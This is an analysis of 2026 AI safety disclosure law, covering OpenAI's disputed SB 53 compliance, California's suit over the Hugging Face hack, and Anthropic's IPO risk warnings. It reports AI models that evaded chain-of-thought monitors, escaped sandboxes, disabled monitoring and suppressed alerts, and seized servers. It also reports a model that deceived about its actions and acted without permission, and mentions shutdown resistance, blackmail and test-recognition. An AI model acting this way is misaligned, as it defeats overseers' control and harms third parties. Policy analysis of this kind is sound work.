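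Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times. OpenAI had assigned no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September, and had instead rated the models under the older Preparedness Framework. For example, OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and below High for AI self-improvement (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

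OpenAI told Forlini it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices matched specific legal requirements.

Whether OpenAI broke a promise depends on a few phrases. It wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". Its passage on deciding whether a risk is acceptable omits that qualification: "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI also promised to publish "details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting", but it did not expressly promise to publish the tier itself.

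The Midas Project can reply that the tier is the main result of the assessment, and that SB 53 requires a summary of the results. OpenAI can answer that its Preparedness ratings are such a summary. OpenAI's answer is fairly convincing for cyberattacks, because the company rated Astra "critical", which gives readers roughly the same information as Tier 3 would.

OpenAI's defence is weaker for loss of control. The Preparedness Framework covers self-improvement but, according to the Midas Project, doesn't assess loss of control. In its newer framework, OpenAI treats self-improvement as part of loss of control and warns that the tiers for the other parts "remain exploratory". A reader of the Astra documents therefore gets no overall rating for loss of control, the danger that worried people most in 2026.

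She can find some of the evidence herself, though. A model at loss-of-control Tier 2 can reliably evade detection, including by people or programs that monitor its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). OpenAI reported in its safety overview for Astra that models of Astra's class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, which resembles part of the Tier 2 description. But OpenAI had mostly seen this behaviour when it told the model to evade monitoring, and thought the risk might be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. It also found Astra less likely overall to break safety restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model. An outsider can reasonably ask whether Astra belongs in Tier 2, but only OpenAI has the evidence to answer.

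A published tier would also have been less useful than both sides of the argument suggest. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian account of Fortune's report, reports the Midas Project's complaint that outsiders cannot tell whether Astra has the safeguards its tier requires. But the framework does not list safeguards for each tier. It only commits OpenAI to tailoring them to the model "as appropriate", so readers could not have used it to check the safeguards even if OpenAI had printed "Tier 2" in the system card. The framework also does not define any tiers for harmful manipulation, so OpenAI could hardly have assigned one.

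OpenAI may have learned from the February dispute to promise less. It also had to satisfy the European code of practice, which could explain the new document on its own. Either way, the newer framework is harder to violate because so much of it depends on what OpenAI considers appropriate.

There was little sign of a correction. ConductAtlas (2026), an automated tracker, detected a change to the framework's web page on September 7, but the change affected only links to other pages and came a week before Fortune's report.

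The Midas Project has also argued that SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, may have broken California law by not publishing required transparency material, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. This complaint is about a pure omission, so it should be much easier to settle than the disputes with OpenAI. Officials can check whether a report exists without interpreting anything.

### When companies and officials did respond

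The largest response of the year followed an attack, not a gap in a document. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says OpenAI disclosed the attack to the public and to the European Commission's AI Office. It contrasts the European rules with state laws that may be ill-equipped for such events.

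Fifteen American states then demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In a letter of August 4 on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General (2026), the states accuse OpenAI of failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. The letter cites Reuters and the technology site Tom's Hardware, so the attorneys general relied at least partly on journalists' work. Journalists were evidently important readers here, as in the fraud cases that Dyck and colleagues studied.

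Later in August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) and *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) both connect the request to the attack. This is the clearest change in a developer's policy among these cases. OpenAI was under pressure from officials and the press at the time, so fear of sanctions and damage to its reputation could both have contributed. A company that expects to take costly precautions anyway also has a reason to want its competitors bound by the same rules.

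Disclosure may have played a larger part in OpenAI's September decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and it sometimes continued with a task without asking permission. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reports that Altman presented the decision as a normal one about a model that would not have been good for users.

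The people who stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra were therefore inside OpenAI. They may still have considered how readers would react, because a company that releases a model has to publish a report on it, and a report admitting to more deception could have hurt sales. But OpenAI could have withheld the model to protect its users even without a disclosure law, so the case is weak evidence that such laws work through either informed readers or liability for omissions.

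Officials can also affect a release directly. In mid-2026 the US government restricted access to GPT-5.6 and to Anthropic's Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Anthropic announced on June 30 that the government had lifted the restrictions on Fable 5, and made the model available worldwide again the next day. Restricting access is closer to the SEC's old practice of delaying a share sale than to a penalty for an omission, though officials had more to consider than the quality of a document.

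Readers outside government noticed the most worrying passage in the Astra documents. The day after the release, Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that the model was better at avoiding monitoring. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, which analyses the release for business readers, highlighted the same finding. A technical finding therefore reached potential customers in plain language, as the information channel requires. It is unknown whether any of them bought less of the product as a result.

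These cases are weak evidence about how well the law works. If officials acted publicly on a third of all allegations like the Midas Project's, the chance that they would act on none of three would still be (2/3)<sup>3</sup>, or about 30%. The September allegations are recent, and officials could be investigating them in secret. These are also only the cases that reached the news. If a developer quietly improved a model to avoid having to write about its flaws, no outsider would know.

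### Comparing the documents

Readers can't easily put pressure on a developer if they can't tell whether its promises are better than a competitor's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) tried to compare 12 companies' frameworks by scoring them on 65 weighted criteria. The researchers adapted the criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance.

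Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. These scores measure how much a company commits to in writing. A company could raise its score by adding a promise and then break it, while a careful company that writes little down would score low. Low scores are less surprising in a young industry than they would be in aviation, but they confirm that many frameworks are too incomplete or vague for an outsider to check.

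A common format would make such comparisons easier, but only if developers used the same tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposal for governing frontier AI, warned that comparable transparency reports and third-party audits would rely on methods that do not yet exist. For instance, there is no agreed way to measure loss of control.

Other countries have similar gaps. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Most were better prepared institutionally than they were to check whether companies complied.

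### Who can afford to be critical

The Midas Project's main advantage over an auditor is that it doesn't need OpenAI as a client. But it has little money, and criticism can be expensive. Before SB 53 took effect, OpenAI had served subpoenas on the Midas Project and its founder. Encode, which had worked on the law, publicly accused the company of intimidation, as Goldman reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (2025). Whatever the reason for it, a subpoena takes up a small group's time and costs it legal fees. Because Encode had worked on the law, Calvin was not a neutral reader when he disputed OpenAI's interpretation of its framework in February.

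Outside evaluators have access only while the developer invites them. In its framework, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek the views of outside experts. It let three outside investigators examine the Hugging Face attack but, according to Obsolete's *The AI Race Was Already Out of Control*, not a later incident in which a swarm of agents took control of a cluster of the company's research servers. The writer's belief that nobody should build such systems influences his account, but the dispute illustrates how a developer can choose which events an independent expert sees.

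OpenAI also has a reader with more authority than any outsider, the Safety and Security Committee of its nonprofit parent. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the committee can supposedly halt a release, and its members are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests in their decisions. That removes one conflict of interest, but it doesn't help the public much unless the committee explains its decisions, because outsiders can't otherwise tell whether it approved a model because the model was safe or because it approves everything.

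An auditor can be paid and still be independent if the company it audits doesn't choose or dismiss it. Illinois makes the developer hire its own auditor, which brings the same problems this arrangement created in accounting. A state office could instead appoint the auditor for a fixed term and bill the developer. The auditor would then not lose its client for reporting a broken promise. It might still hope for consulting work from the same company, so the office would also have to forbid such work.

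## Lawsuits and share offerings that turn on AI safety statements

In November 2026, two leading AI developers faced potentially much larger liability for their safety statements than America's AI safety laws create. On November 16, California sued OpenAI, partly over its assurances about how it tests models. Three days later, Anthropic's shares began trading, and people who bought them in the offering can sue if the prospectus misled them about an important risk.

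### California's case against OpenAI

California's Attorney General sued OpenAI after the company's models attacked Hugging Face in July. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes claims under two general laws. The first, the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state says OpenAI broke it partly by misleading customers and the public about its precautions. The second is public nuisance law, which covers wrongs that affect a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

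The nuisance claim could succeed even if OpenAI had never mentioned safety. To show that OpenAI misled people, the state has to compare what the company said with what it did.

| OpenAI's assurance, as the state describes it | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| It monitored its models robustly | It ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and by its own account learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later |
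| It tested models in sandboxes strong enough to contain them | Agents reached the internet, and OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing |
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | It left out or removed safeguards during training and experiments, and carried on despite evidence that its security was inadequate |

The figure of 80 comes from OpenAI and refers to losses of control, not confirmed cyberattacks. The state also says agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems.

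The complaint draws some of its evidence from two OpenAI publications, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. A month later, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

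Unlike a watchdog group, the attorney general could also demand documents. But the complaint says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, then apart from the number of incidents, he got little that an ordinary reader could not have found.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with the attorney general. Those reports are a reasonable answer to the charge that OpenAI has been secretive since July, but they don't show that its earlier assurances were true. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

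### Why the state might prefer older law

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but neither the caption nor the state's introductory allegations mention SB 53. The state can win without relying on SB 53, though it could still use it, because breaking another statute can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

SB 53 may have been a poor fit because its ban on misleading statements mainly concerns catastrophic risk, while OpenAI's assurances about sandboxes and monitoring also concerned ordinary security. The Unfair Competition Law is not limited to catastrophes, and it does not excuse misleading statements made in good faith. *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* had already pointed out that legislators deliberately made this law broad to cover new kinds of deception.

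The older law's penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the total would depend on what the court counts as a violation. The state has named two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and the company it controls. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it instead counted every customer who saw a misleading assurance, and there were 100,000 of them, the total would be $500 million. Both sums are only illustrations.

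The state also wants OpenAI to return money it gained through unfair practices and give up the profits from them. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the state is seeking court orders that would make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its test environments. OpenAI could not comply with such orders just by rewording a promise.

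If the case succeeds on these grounds, it will show that AI developers were already liable for misleading safety statements before legislators passed AI-specific laws. SB 53 could still help in later cases, because it makes developers publish detailed promises that a court can compare with their conduct. We may learn little from the case about penalties for pure omissions, since the state mainly objects to assurances OpenAI gave rather than a failure to publish a required document.

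Other governments have also turned to general law. Florida sued the same two OpenAI organisations in June 2026 under its deceptive-practices act and common law, according to the Florida Attorney General's complaint. By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged harm to children and deception of adults. British Columbia's suit is closer to an omission case, since it alleges that OpenAI failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by a user who later carried out a school shooting, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). However, a duty to alert someone to a dangerous customer is different from a duty to publish information.

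### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement on June 1, 2026, and amended it five times before publishing it on October 26. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages. SpaceX, which also develops AI models and listed its shares in June, devoted about 38 of its filing's 277 pages to risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

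Anthropic warns in its IPO filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It says that models might resist being shut down or try to blackmail people, and that a model used to build its successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic also admits that it can't guarantee its safeguards are adequate, and that people may get round them or disable them by accident, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

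Expert readers disagreed about how informative this was. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, noted that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. David Hsu of the Wharton business school thought these went beyond ordinary technology risks, because the company was asking investors to fund increasingly autonomous AI while acknowledging that the AI's abilities could outpace safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi calls such filings "mostly repetitious boilerplate" and complains that this one mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger.

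The warnings are partly boilerplate, as critics complain. Many end by saying that the problem "could adversely affect our business", as shown by the extracts in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But some passages would not fit most companies' prospectuses. A September draft said that models may recognise when Anthropic is testing them, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Investors can use that disclosure to judge how far to trust the company's test results.

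Some Anthropic staff had been much blunter in public. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science research, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the decade and said the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. The State of AI, a trade publication, observed that talking about existential risk had unusually few consequences for Anthropic until it had to do so in a document that its directors sign and banks underwrite. An investor would still struggle to win a case over the difference in tone, because the prospectus does mention the danger and Hubinger was giving his own estimate, which anyone could read before buying shares.

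The main warnings changed little before the sale. Press accounts of both the September draft and the October filing include the passages about existential risk, resisting shutdown and blackmail. *Anthropic's S-1* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a November 2 amendment added third-quarter results and filled in a blank table of contractual obligations. It mentions no change to the safety text, but it focuses on missing financial figures, so smaller revisions are possible.

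Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings. The company had expected a price of $70 to $78 but sold the shares at $83, and they closed their first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). This doesn't prove that buyers ignored the warnings, because they had read about rogue AI agents for months and may already have allowed for the danger in what they were willing to pay.

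### What section 11 adds

Section 11 of the Securities Act gives Anthropic's investors a right to sue that the state AI safety laws don't give the public. It also pressures underwriters to investigate. Anthropic had 22 underwriters, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Underwriters rarely publish what they checked, so outsiders can't tell whether these banks had an engineer examine any of the safety claims.

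In its prospectus, Anthropic lists dangers but also says it has strict guardrails and restricted-access programmes to prevent misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Suppose, for illustration, that one of these guardrails had already failed and the prospectus omitted this. If the shares fell to $63, $20 below the offering price, when the failure became public, and Anthropic proved that $12 of the drop came from a general fall in AI shares, investors could claim the remaining $8 on each of the 980 million shares sold, or $7.84 billion.

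Each additional dollar of loss per share that Anthropic couldn't attribute to another cause would add $980 million in damages, or 980 times the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53.

The actual payment would probably be much smaller. Section 11 measures losses from the offering price, so someone who paid $111.50 when trading opened could not recover the amount paid above the $83 offering price. The shares would have to fall about 15% from the first day's close before anyone had a claim. Buyers must also show that their shares came from the offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023). That becomes harder once employees and early investors start selling their own shares on the same exchange, and Anthropic's prospectus lists about 23 dates or events that could allow such sales.

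The earlier objection that managers rarely pay for misleading investors is weaker here because each of Anthropic's seven founders planned to keep shares worth more than $18 billion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The company was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offering price, so a $7.84 billion payment would cost each founder roughly $100 million. But outside shareholders can't easily replace the founders, who together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

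Long warnings do not protect a company completely, because American courts have treated a warning that something *could* happen as misleading when it had already happened. Anthropic seems to have taken some care over this, since the filing cites recent cybersecurity incidents as examples of what can go wrong. The courts' approach gives developers a reason to look for past failures before describing future ones, the kind of investigation Sale expects disclosure rules to encourage.

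### Harm to people who own no shares

A large potential claim by investors may not make up for the small penalties in AI safety law, because section 11 protects people who buy shares and takes harm to anyone else into account only if that harm lowers the share price.

Suppose an AI accident does $50 billion of damage to strangers, who recover only $5 billion from Anthropic. Spread over roughly 18 billion shares, that payment would lower the price by about 28 cents a share if nothing else affected it. Even if the prospectus had hidden the danger and the price was already below $83, investors could claim only about $270 million under section 11, and none of it would go to the people who were hurt.

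The price could fall much further if customers left or governments restricted the company's models. It could also fall when Anthropic had done nothing wrong, since the company warns in its prospectus that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation. The change in share price is therefore a poor measure of how much harm a company has done.

Share prices also can't reflect the full harm of a disaster that would cost far more than the company is worth, because shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares. Anthropic warns that even the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident. If a disaster killed most of humanity, no market or court would be left to respond.

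An accurate warning also defeats the investors' claim without making anyone safer. If a developer warns investors that its model may escape control, then releases it and loses control of it, the investors knew of the risk when they bought their shares, but the people whose systems the model attacks never agreed to it.

Securities law also covers only the developers that sell securities. OpenAI had not yet listed its shares, and Sam Altman said it had delayed the listing to address safety concerns. Its private investors can still sue for fraud, but nobody can bring a section 11 claim until it makes a public offering.

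Suits based on the danger itself address harm to outsiders more directly. California's nuisance claim is one example. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups has also sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. These claims could apply even to a company that had described its risks fully and accurately, though courts may be reluctant to hold it responsible for a disaster that hasn't occurred.

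### Whether the threat of a suit brings more disclosure

Anthropic wrote 93 pages about risk, while SpaceX, which had to follow the same securities rules, wrote less than half as much. The difference probably owes more to the companies than to the law. Anthropic had discussed catastrophic risk for years without the pressure of liability, and its system cards had already described models that recognise tests, so its 93 pages may be weaker evidence than they seem that liability makes developers disclose more.

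The September draft also left out what Anthropic's safety work cost, calling it only "resource-intensive." That same month, Anthropic said elsewhere that safety had received about 6% of the computing power used for its AI research during a sample week in July. Investors could therefore find a rough measure of its effort, but not in the draft of the document that would expose the company to liability under section 11. This fits the worry that companies keep precise statements out of prospectuses, although one missing number is weak evidence for it.

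The attorney general opened his investigation in September, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The threat of a suit did not stop OpenAI from publishing its finding about disabled monitoring in October and its research on supervision in November. But the state says the company refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI may have been more willing to publish findings in its own words than to hand over records that somebody else could interpret.

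The suit gives OpenAI's lawyers a new reason for caution, because the state has quoted the company's research against it. They could advise the company to publish less research or to stop making confident promises about its sandboxes. The second would harm the public much less, but it is too early to tell which they will recommend.

Anthropic's filing may provide better evidence sooner. During a confidential review, SEC staff often ask companies to expand their discussion of risks, and the SEC normally publishes its letters at least 20 business days after the review ends. Those letters should show whether the staff asked for any of Anthropic's safety warnings.
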